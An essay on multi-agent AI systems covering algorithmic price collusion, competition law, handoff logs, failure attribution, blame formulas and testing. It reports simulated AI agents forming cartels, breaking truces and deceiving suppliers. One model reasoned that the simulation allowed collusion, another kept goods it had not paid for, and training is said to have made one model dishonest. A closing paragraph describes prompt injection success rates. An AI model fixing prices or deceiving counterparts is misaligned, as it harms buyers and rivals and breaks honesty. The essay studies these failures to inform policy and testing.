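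The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In their 2020 working paper, they found that in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs having to learn, but the researchers could not examine the software to confirm this.

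Language models removed the need for long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and had them compete for a few hundred rounds. The agents charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers reminded them that lower prices usually sell more, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. The instructions did not mention collusion, so a shop owner could write something very similar in good faith.

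### Language models in simulated markets

Anthropic's August 2026 report on multi-agent systems includes a pricing experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

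The first result is clear, since agreeing on a minimum price is plainly cartel behavior. The matching prices in the second are harder to interpret, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge identical prices. The matching matters only if the matched price was well above cost.

Agents also form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, can email the others, and tries to finish with the most money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

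In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 partly explained the earlier misconduct. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It removed the training for Opus 4.8. The explanation does not mention cartels or cover Opus 4.6.

According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the bad behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a different account. The lying and the attempts to dominate competitors had gone, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it asked itself whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. (Anthropic's card discusses a version of the test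 in which the model runs its business alone, which may be why it reports no such problem.)

The change also made the model worse at buying. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. A developer that removes training to make a model behave better may also remove skills its customers pay for.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, some of that difference could be chance. In July, three models shared a simulated street in San Francisco. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, the journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least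 $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Sales of water from Claude Opus 5's machine fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the cut, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, and demanded a penalty.

Opus 5 was no more reliable as a partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all its runs. At one point the model recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up products anyway.

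The most recent result is more encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion among the three models. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, so a model can do well there without colluding. But all three models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which a developer testing only for collusion would have missed.

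These agents often realise that they are in a simulation, which may make them more likely to break rules. Companies have only recently begun to price with language models, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that there are not yet enough public data to study such pricing at scale. The simulations show that today's models can form cartels, but not how often they do so in real shops.

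### A prohibition and a penalty

The obvious remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and they could not message each other. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm dominating one product and facing little competition in it. The study graded each run by how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated each market was, compared with what competing firms would do.

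The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Without any rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition in the agents' prompts lowered this only to 44.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion grade was higher with the prohibition than without it.

In the third condition, a separate program monitored the firms' published output and enforced the rules. It first warned a firm, then took 35%, 75% and finally all of its profit for the round, and could suspend a firm that persisted. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Collusion fell in all six pairings of models, three of which matched models from different companies. Without enforcement, these mixed pairs had colluded about as much as pairs of identical models, so buying agents from different developers may do little to prevent collusion.

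The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If a firm gains $100 by colluding and has a one-in-four chance of being penalized, the penalty has to be at least $400. An agent that maximizes only profit will then comply, regardless of how it evaluates the rule itself.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the penalties worked. The program punished firms for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to grade the runs, so other forms of collusion could have gone both unpunished and unmeasured. The firms' combined profit fell by about 16%, but the fines account for part of that. The comparison with the written prohibition is still useful to developers, because adding a line to the prompt is the easiest precaution to take, and here it had almost no effect.

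### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements between companies, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. Under both laws, a company may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them on its own. If every petrol station on a road charges the same high price, that alone breaks neither law.

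A practical reason for this is that a court can order companies to stop meeting to discuss prices, but it would have more trouble ordering a petrol station owner to ignore the price across the road, or to charge what they would have charged without thinking ahead.

The private channel in Anthropic's experiment and the emails in the Arena are comparatively easy cases, because two managers who sent those messages would have committed their companies to an illegal agreement. Courts would still have to decide whether an AI agent's message counts as its company's act. In *VM Remonts* (2016), which involved a human contractor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. If courts treat AI agents similarly, each published report of a cartel in a simulation makes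 it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen its agent's collusion.

The learning programs in the two kiosks are the hard case because buyers pay what a cartel would have charged, but no one agreed to fix prices. The programs exchanged no messages, and the owners may not know about each other's programs.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes banning pricing programs that use certain strategies, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Courts look for communication between people because they cannot observe a manager's plan to punish price cuts. A program's strategy is easier to examine, he argues, because an investigator can give the program a rival's price cut and record how it responds.

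That proposal suits a program with a fixed rule better than it suits a language model, whose response may change with the wording of its prompt. Reading the model's reasoning won't reliably help either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. An investigator could read such a model's honest explanation and find no plan to collude.

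### When competitors share a supplier

Competitors who never speak to one another can still be connected through a software company they all use. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub. Courts usually also need evidence that each competitor joined knowing that the others would.

The leading example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information, such as the rents in their signed leases, which the software used to recommend rents to the others. A landlord could thus benefit from a rival's private records without talking to the rival.

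RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and allows it to be trained on such data only if the data is at least twelve months old. RealPage must also redesign features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

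The settlement is about shared data more than shared software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by separately licensing the same pricing software. On appeal, the plaintiffs did not argue that the software passed confidential data between the hotels. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model are more like the hotels than the landlords, as long as the developer keeps the shops' data separate.

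California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, restricts common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The definition is not limited to confidential data, so an agent that reads rivals' posted prices could fall under it if at least two businesses use it. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends.

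The word "distributing" means the law can reach developers that sell pricing software but set no prices themselves. AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's competition statute. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. To win, the plaintiff still has to prove a conspiracy or coercion, so AB 325 does not make it illegal for the two kiosks' programs to learn to keep prices high without either.

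### What a developer should do about it

A single developer can often end the high prices by changing only its own agent, whereas in the medicine shortage no developer could have helped that way. If either kiosk's program competed on price, the high price would not last, and the German study found higher margins only where both stations had the software. But the customer of the developer that made the change would earn $20 a week instead of $40, while a human owner could lawfully keep the price high by watching the kiosk opposite. A general duty to make every agent compete harder than the law requires of its owner would be hard to justify.

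The strongest case is for keeping customers' confidential data apart. A supplier that serves competing sellers is the only party that can see all their data, and it can keep the data separate without making any customer's agent worse at its job. It should not use one seller's private prices or stock levels to advise a rival, even where no court has yet forbidden this. The same applies to the memory of an agent that works for several competitors in turn.

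Developers should also have a firm duty to prevent explicit price agreements, because no owner has a right to fix prices with a competitor. An agent developer can block messages between a pricing agent and rival sellers, which works whether or not the model follows instructions. Blocking messages will not stop tacit collusion, but it would have prevented the agents in Anthropic's experiment from agreeing on minimum prices.

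A duty about training objectives has to be narrower than a ban on training agents to make a profit, which would rule out most commercial agents. The developer also may not know in advance which training will produce a cartel. Anthropic was apparently surprised by the effects of its business training. But when a developer trains agents in simulated markets, it can treat an agent's agreement with a competitor as a failure, however much money the agreement made. It should be especially careful when it trains copies of an agent against one another, because they may learn to cooperate at the buyers' expense.

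A developer should also test a pricing agent against rivals, including copies of itself, before selling it. It can measure the profit gain and then force one seller to cut its price to see whether the others retaliate, as Calvano and colleagues did. A gain of 0.8 followed by retaliation would be a good reason to change the product. The developer cannot reasonably promise a gain of zero, since human sellers in small markets also charge more than the competitive price. A fairer comparison would be with the customer's previous pricing method. A company that trains a general-purpose model knows much less about its customers' markets, but it can test whether the model tends to propose cartels.

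Once a developer knows of a bad test result, it should also tell its business customers, who may be liable for what their agents agree to, and repeat the test on each new model. Fable 5 formed cartels within weeks of Anthropic announcing that it had corrected Opus 4.7's training. A developer that supplies most of the sellers in a small market has a further reason to act on a bad result, because its product may be keeping the price high.

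### The objection from useful cooperation

Some coordination between competitors' agents is valuable. A rule that stopped agents from cooperating with rivals could also stop two delivery companies from sharing a half-empty lorry, or keep agents from warning one another about a fraudulent supplier. Anderson warns that training against one failure can encourage another. Agents trained to cooperate may collude, and agents trained to compete may exploit others.

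An article in ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, argues that AI companies could also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by forming an alliance to share safety information. Developers might therefore hesitate to discuss with competitors the failures they need to solve together.

The objection is persuasive against a ban on all coordination, but most of the duties above apply to coordination on particular subjects. Sellers' agents have no good reason to agree on prices or on which customers each will serve, though they often have good reason to agree on how to state a delivery date. For example, a common format for passing on a forecast's margin of error would leave X, Y and Z free to compete on price and speed.

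Scarce goods are a harder case. If fifty hospitals' agents agreed to limit their orders, they might prevent a shortage, but competing buyers would also be agreeing on how much to buy, which competition law can forbid. A limit the wholesaler set on its own would usually avoid this problem.

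## Tracing a harm and dividing responsibility for it

An investigator looking into the late medicine would start at the hospital, whose records show only that its purchasing agent accepted a Friday delivery from Y. To explain the delay, the investigator has to find Z's forecast, notice that its margin of error never reached the hospital, and show that passing it on would have made a difference. It makes sense to divide responsibility among X, Y and Z only after that work is done. Formulas exist for dividing it, but they take the facts as given.

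### Identity, authority and handoffs

Srinivasan wants a record of every handoff between agents that shows which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Even a complete record of what an agent did is of little use to the patient if nobody can tell which company built the agent. An agent's identity must therefore be traceable to a company, for instance through a digital certificate that only that company can issue. It should also include a version number, because an update can change how an agent behaves.

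Identity alone does not show what an agent was allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third states what the user has authorised the agent to do. Y could then check that the hospital had authorised X's agent to spend the money. If Y's agent passed part of the job to Z's, it could pass on a narrower permission, such as permission to see the delivery address but not to pay for anything. After a harm, these credentials would help show whether an agent had exceeded its authority or the hospital had granted too much.

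*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a log of handoffs in which each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. Z's agent would sign a forecast of Friday, with a 90% chance of being right to within two days. Y's agent would sign a promise of delivery on Friday and cite that forecast. Anyone who compared the two messages could see that Y's agent had dropped the margin of error. The system also computes a short fingerprint of all the messages at regular intervals and gives it to every party, so the others can tell if anyone later alters the log.

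Du and Chen tested this on simulated robot accidents. When they added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis assigned blame to an innocent party in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed log because they failed verification. Deleting messages made the findings less certain, but each deletion left a visible gap with the author's name attached.

A signature proves who sent a message but not whether it is true. The log also misses anything agents do outside it. The fifty purchasing agents in the medicine shortage never exchanged a message, so even a perfect log of handoffs would show fifty unrelated orders. An investigator would need the wholesaler's stock records to see how the orders combined.

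### What existing standards provide

Some of this already exists. The A2A protocol lets a company sign its agent's published description so others can check where it came from. MCP supports OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. Srinivasan cites OpenTelemetry as another example. It is an open-source project for monitoring software, and it has published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

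These standards mostly help a company follow events inside its own systems. They don't require Y to keep a record of Z's forecast or show it to the hospital. A permission the hospital gave X's agent also won't automatically stay traceable when Y's agent hands work to Z's. Srinivasan thinks that much of the technology is taking shape and that what's missing is a legal mandate to use it. That may be too optimistic about the technology, since a mandate needs an agreed identity standard, and the main official US effort is at an early stage.

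The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs that effort. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the paper proposes a demonstration project that would use commercially available technology and lead to a practical guide. Later that month NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which also covers security. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting the feedback and its next steps in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

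The project concerns agents in enterprise settings, where a company already knows its own staff and software. This is a sensible place to begin, but X, Y and Z have the harder problem of recognising one another's certificates without previous dealings. A guide written for a single company's systems won't by itself give them a reason to do so.

### What the records cost

A full log of the late medicine delivery would reveal that the hospital was about to run out of a particular drug, and perhaps which patient needed it. It would also reveal Y's routes and prices, and that Y buys its forecasts from Z, all of which a competitor would like to know. If rival sellers' agents shared a log, they could see one another's confidential prices. RealPage was sued over similar sharing of confidential data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses the further danger that collecting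 such records could concentrate power as well as erode privacy.

Each company can keep its own messages and share only the fingerprints, which reveal very little if the companies compute them properly. When something goes wrong, an investigator can ask for the few relevant messages and check them against the fingerprints. The companies can delete routine messages after a fixed period and keep those linked to a reported harm for longer.

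A company with good records is easier to blame than one with none, which may discourage developers from keeping them. Du and Chen argue that missing evidence should never count as proof of innocence. Their system reports each party's responsibility as a range, and destroying a record can widen the range but cannot lower its upper end. An investigator could apply the same principle without their software. For example, if Y cannot produce the forecast it relied on, the investigator should not give Y the benefit of the resulting doubt.

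### How well failures can be located

Finding the mistake that caused a failure in a long log is also difficult. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. Three experts labelled each one with the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then read the logs and tried to find the same error. On this benchmark, called Who&When, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the error and 14.2% for identifying the step where it occurred.

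Later methods do much better. On the same 184 failures, the method in *DeFA* (2026) identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. It works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces how a mistake spread. But on logs of 33 to 130 steps, it identifies the right step only 17.2% of the time. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the right step in 50.0% of failures by automatically assembled teams, but only 32.8% of failures by a team that people designed, whose logs can run to 130 steps.

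Newer models do not solve the problem just by reading the log. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without any special method. None found the right step in more than about 12% of the failures by the human-designed team. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which could well do better.

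Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures, each made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. On a sample of these, the method in *DeFA* identified the responsible agent in 85.4% of cases and the faulty step in 80.3%. Planting an error guarantees that each test case has a correct answer, but real failures can have several causes, and in the late-medicine case no agent departed from its specification.

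A method's accuracy at naming the right agent can also overstate how well it explains a failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of the human-designed team's failures but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. That may be good enough for an engineer who only needs to know where to start looking, but it would be a poor basis for making a company pay.

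*BLADE* (2026) describes a method that suits the late medicine case well. For selected handoffs, a model checks whether the receiving agent preserved the meaning of what it was given, and whether it treated something uncertain as established fact. Y's agent would fail this check. On four sets of failures, adding these findings to information about which messages each step relied on raised step accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The gain is small, but it is a reason for a handoff log to keep what an agent received as well as what it sent.

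A more basic limitation is that the benchmarks are usually designed around a single culprit. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the answers of several experts, on the grounds that they may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure. Du and Chen re-examined the Who&When failures and found that in 58.7% of them, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. Picking the earliest error is convenient for engineers, but it avoids the problem of many hands by ignoring most of those who contributed to the failure.

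A language model used to judge who caused a harm may also blame someone when nobody was at fault. Du and Chen gave language-model judges 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible. The judges blamed someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". They ran on an older model, so current ones may do this less often, but an investigator should include some blameless accidents when testing any such tool.

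### Running the failure again

Even an accurate reading of a log shows what came before a failure, not necessarily what caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should test the claim. The tester restores the system to a saved state, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. In the case of the late medicine, an investigator would return the system to its state just before X's agent accepted the offer, add Z's margin to Y's message, and see whether X's agent still accepted.

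Restoring a saved state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. They restored five copies of each state, and every copy had the same digital fingerprint as the original. When run, the copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

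An investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed this. The test used a fixed script in place of a language model, so it doesn't show how far a real agent would have strayed. When a model runs on another company's servers, the investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and then has to run the original and the altered version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

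When three companies are involved, re-running the failure also requires access to all three agents. X cannot restart Y's agent, and Z may have replaced its forecasting model since the delivery. So a developer whose agent works with agents run by strangers should save the model version, instructions and tool results along with the messages, at least for tasks where a failure could injure someone. Companies that work together regularly could agree beforehand to help re-run a serious failure.

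### Measuring each party's contribution

Once the investigator has established all the facts, they can apply the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the late medicine has three causes, but none of the fifty orders counts as a cause of the shortage.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that also works for cases like the shortage:

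degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could change the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. In the shortage, 25 other agents would have to hold back before one more order made the difference, so each order has degree 1/26.

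A party's degree of responsibility depends on how much detail the investigator includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the description includes only the two throws, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, a command log may record that two agents ordered a robot to move but not that one of the orders never took effect.

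Degrees of responsibility are not shares, and they need not add up to 1. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture, does produce shares. To apply it to a harm, imagine that the parties make their omissions one at a time, and note whose omission first makes the harm inevitable. Then do this for every possible order:

Shapley share = (number of orders in which the party tips the outcome) / (number of possible orders)

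This simple version works when the harm either happens or doesn't, and when a further omission can never prevent it. For harms of varying size, each party's share is the average amount of harm that its omission adds.

### The hospital case in numbers

Suppose now that each of the three agents should check whether an order is urgent and flag it if it is, but all three developers left this check out. The carrier upgrades an order to express delivery only if at least two agents flag it, so any two omissions are enough to delay the medicine.

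No developer's omission is a but-for cause. If X alone had included the check, there would have been only one flag, and the medicine would still have been late. But if Y had included it, X's choice would have determined whether the medicine was late. This requires one change besides X's own, so *k* is 1 and X's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of Y and Z.

Under a second rule, the carrier upgrades the order if X's agent flags it, or if both of the other agents do. The delay then happens only if X and at least one of Y and Z omit the check. X could have prevented it alone, so X has degree 1. Y and Z could each have prevented it only if the other had also included the check, so each has degree 1/2.

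There are six orders in which the three omissions could occur. The table shows whose omission makes the delay inevitable in each.

| Order of omissions | First rule: any two omissions | Second rule: X's omission and Y's or Z's |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y | Y |
| X, Z, Y | Z | Z |
| Y, X, Z | X | X |
| Y, Z, X | Z | X |
| Z, X, Y | X | X |
| Z, Y, X | Y | X |

Under the first rule, each developer appears twice in six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. Under the second, X appears four times and Y and Z once each, which gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

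In the original late-medicine case, all three contributions were necessary, so each developer has degree 1. Their Shapley shares are still 1/3 each, because whichever contribution is added last completes the set. The shares are therefore the same whether every developer could have prevented the delay alone or none could. The degrees would be more useful to a regulator deciding which companies could have stopped the harm. Dividing a fixed bill requires shares, though courts have their own methods for that.

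Du and Chen report that their program, which uses degrees of responsibility, had an average error of 0.16 on a set of simulated failures, compared with 0.22 for Shapley shares. But they defined the correct answer in terms of degrees of responsibility, so the comparison does not show that degrees are the fairer measure.

### What each developer could have known

None of these figures depends on what the parties knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected its act to have. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to be the one with live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

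The same calculation works for Z under the carrier's first rule. Suppose Z had good reason to think that other developers leave out the urgency check 10% of the time, independently of one another. Then there is an 18% chance that exactly one of X and Y left it out, in which case Z's omission is decisive and has degree 1. There is a 1% chance that both did, in which case Z's omission has degree 1/2. Z's degree of blame is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.185.

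Now suppose published reports had shown that half of all developers leave out the check. The chances become 50% and 25%, and Z's degree of blame rises to 0.625, even though Z did the same thing in both cases.

Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care about what a party should have known instead of what it did know. They imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed, but much higher if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. Developers have an equivalent duty to follow reports of failures elsewhere, so a company that avoids reading them should not receive the lower degree of blame.

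*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) extends this approach to groups. It first measures how much a group could have expected to reduce the chance of the harm by acting differently, given what it knew, and then uses the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. This helps with the shortage, where no developer could have done anything alone but 26 of them together could have prevented it. The measure also takes into account how hard it would have been to act differently. Getting 26 companies that had never heard of one another to agree would have been very hard, which is a good reason to blame them less.

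### What the formulas leave open

Each calculation compares what a party did with an alternative that somebody has to choose. Suppose X's purchasing agent should have allowed one spare day. With the same two-day overrun, the medicine would still have arrived a day late, so X's choice was not a but-for cause of the delay. If the agent should have allowed two spare days, the medicine would have arrived on time, so X's choice was a but-for cause. Nobody can tell from the log how many spare days X owed the hospital.

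Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that Shapley shares can discourage improvement when the baseline is the best that the agents could have achieved. Suppose a delivery is ten days late. X could have saved one day by adopting a new booking system. Y could have saved eight by changing the route, but only if X kept its old system. A joint redesign would have saved all ten. The Shapley value assigns 1.5 days of the delay to X and 8.5 to Y. If X had adopted the new system, the delivery would have been nine days late, and only the joint redesign could have saved more time. The Shapley value would then assign 4.5 days to each, so X would have tripled its own share by reducing the delay.

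Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method without this defect, but it leaves some of the harm unassigned. This is a reasonable trade-off if the purpose is to encourage better behaviour, but less acceptable if the purpose is to compensate the patient fully.

Omissions raise a similar difficulty. Many people failed to save the patient from the delay, including the maker of the hospital's payroll agent, who could in principle have programmed it to telephone the pharmacy. Counting every such failure would make the list of causes endless. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that gives more weight to departures from normal or typical practice than to following it. This excludes the payroll agent's maker. But if nearly every developer drops margins of error, Y's omission was normal too, and the refinement could excuse a bad habit because it is widespread.

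Du and Chen instead count an omission only if the party had a registered duty to act. This makes the dispute explicit but does not resolve it. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Anyone who publishes such a finding should therefore also publish the standard used.

An agent can also have a high degree of responsibility without being at fault. Du and Chen simulated a malicious agent that behaved harmfully only when an innocent agent had sent a message. The innocent agent was therefore a but-for cause of the harm in all 600 trials, although it had followed every rule. Their system recorded the innocent agent's involvement but did not find it culpable, because culpability required the agent to have breached a duty of its own.

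### From an agent's share to a developer's

The formulas assign shares to whatever the investigator lists as a party. Suppose Y had built its logistics service as two agents, one to choose the route and another to report the date, and that both were necessary for the delay. If the investigator lists the four agents, each has a Shapley share of 1/4, so Y's two agents together have 1/2. If the investigator lists the three companies instead, Y has 1/3, even though its conduct is the same. To hold companies responsible, it makes more sense to list the companies and the decisions they made.

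Several companies may also have contributed to a single agent's omission. X's agent might have failed to flag the order because the model tends to ignore deadlines, because X never mentioned urgency in its instructions, or because the hospital had switched off flagging to save money. An investigator can test these explanations by running the task again with a different model, different instructions or flagging switched on. If only the different instructions prevent the delay, the evidence points to X. If either a better model or better instructions would have prevented it, the result does not show which company should have acted.

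Under the carrier's first rule, no agent developer's omission was a but-for cause of the delay. But if all three agents ran on the same model and missed the urgency for the same reason, changing that model alone would have prevented the delay. The model developer then has degree 1, and the agent developers have a lower degree. That doesn't necessarily make the model developer the most blameworthy, since it may have warned its customers to build the check themselves.

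Developers can also design systems so that these questions arise less often. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which several agents together determine an outcome. They call an agent individually responsible for an outcome if that agent could have prevented it alone. They prove that, when every agent can see what the others have done, the only procedures that always leave someone individually responsible are "elected dictatorships", in which, roughly, the agents' choices always lead to a point where one of them has the final say.

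This is a strong condition, and companies have good reasons not to give one another that much power. In the case of the late medicine, though, meeting it might require only a rule that the hospital's own agent must confirm an urgent delivery after seeing the original forecast and its margin. X would then clearly be responsible for building that confirmation step properly. The rule would work only if Y passed the forecast on and someone had tested that X's agent could understand it.

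## Testing agents together and limiting what they can do

If X knew that its agent would meet Z's, it could test whether its agent understood Z's forecasts. But X sells an agent that finds partners in a public directory, so X cannot test every combination of agents before release. It can still test the most likely or most dangerous combinations, and limit the damage from failures its tests miss.

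### How many combinations there are

Twenty agents can form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). Counting groups of every size from two to twenty, there are 1,048,555. These totals assume one copy of each agent and one task. With ten tasks, the groups of three alone require 11,400 tests. Whenever one of the twenty agents gets a new model, 19 pairs and 171 groups of three need testing again.

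Developers also need to run each test many times, because agents do not act the same way every time. Suppose two agents fail in one of every 1,000 interactions. A developer that observes 300 interactions has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the agents then interact a million times, they will fail about 1,000 times.

Developers can reduce the number of combinations they test. Most prominent agents are built on three model families, which form only 6 pairs and 10 groups of three, including those that repeat a family. The software around the model also matters, so these 16 combinations are only a first check. A developer can also organise its tests by type of failure. For example, X can use one scripted partner, rather than 19 different logistics agents, to learn what its own agent does when a partner reports an estimate as a firm date.

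The test also has to measure the overall result. X's agent would pass any test of whether it followed its specification, but fail a test of whether the hospital kept the medicine in stock. Reid and colleagues use the term "task verification gap" for cases where someone checks each agent's behaviour but nobody checks the overall result against what the user wanted.

### Ways of testing, and what they miss

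Simulated populations are good at finding failures that depend on quantities. If X ran fifty copies of its purchasing agent against a simulated wholesaler with 1,000 doses, it would see the shortage immediately, but with 5,000 doses it would see nothing wrong. Anderson mentions an experiment in which harmful ideas spread between agents but were easy to stop, and suggests this may be partly because it is hard to invent ideas that would spread among real agents.

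Testing with rivals' agents removes some of this guesswork. Andon Labs already does this with models from several companies in its vending-machine simulation. But the agent that a rival's customers use has its own instructions and tools, so a rented model alone doesn't reproduce it. The rival may also change the model, instructions or tools soon after the test.

A developer can also test an agent against counterparts that are deliberately faulty or hostile. A faulty one might send an old stock figure, place the same order twice or stop replying halfway through a task. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but a scripted counterpart won't reveal failures that develop as two agents adapt to each other.

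The most common hostile test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it withstood 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an agent open to strangers may face many attacks. If each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks would succeed.

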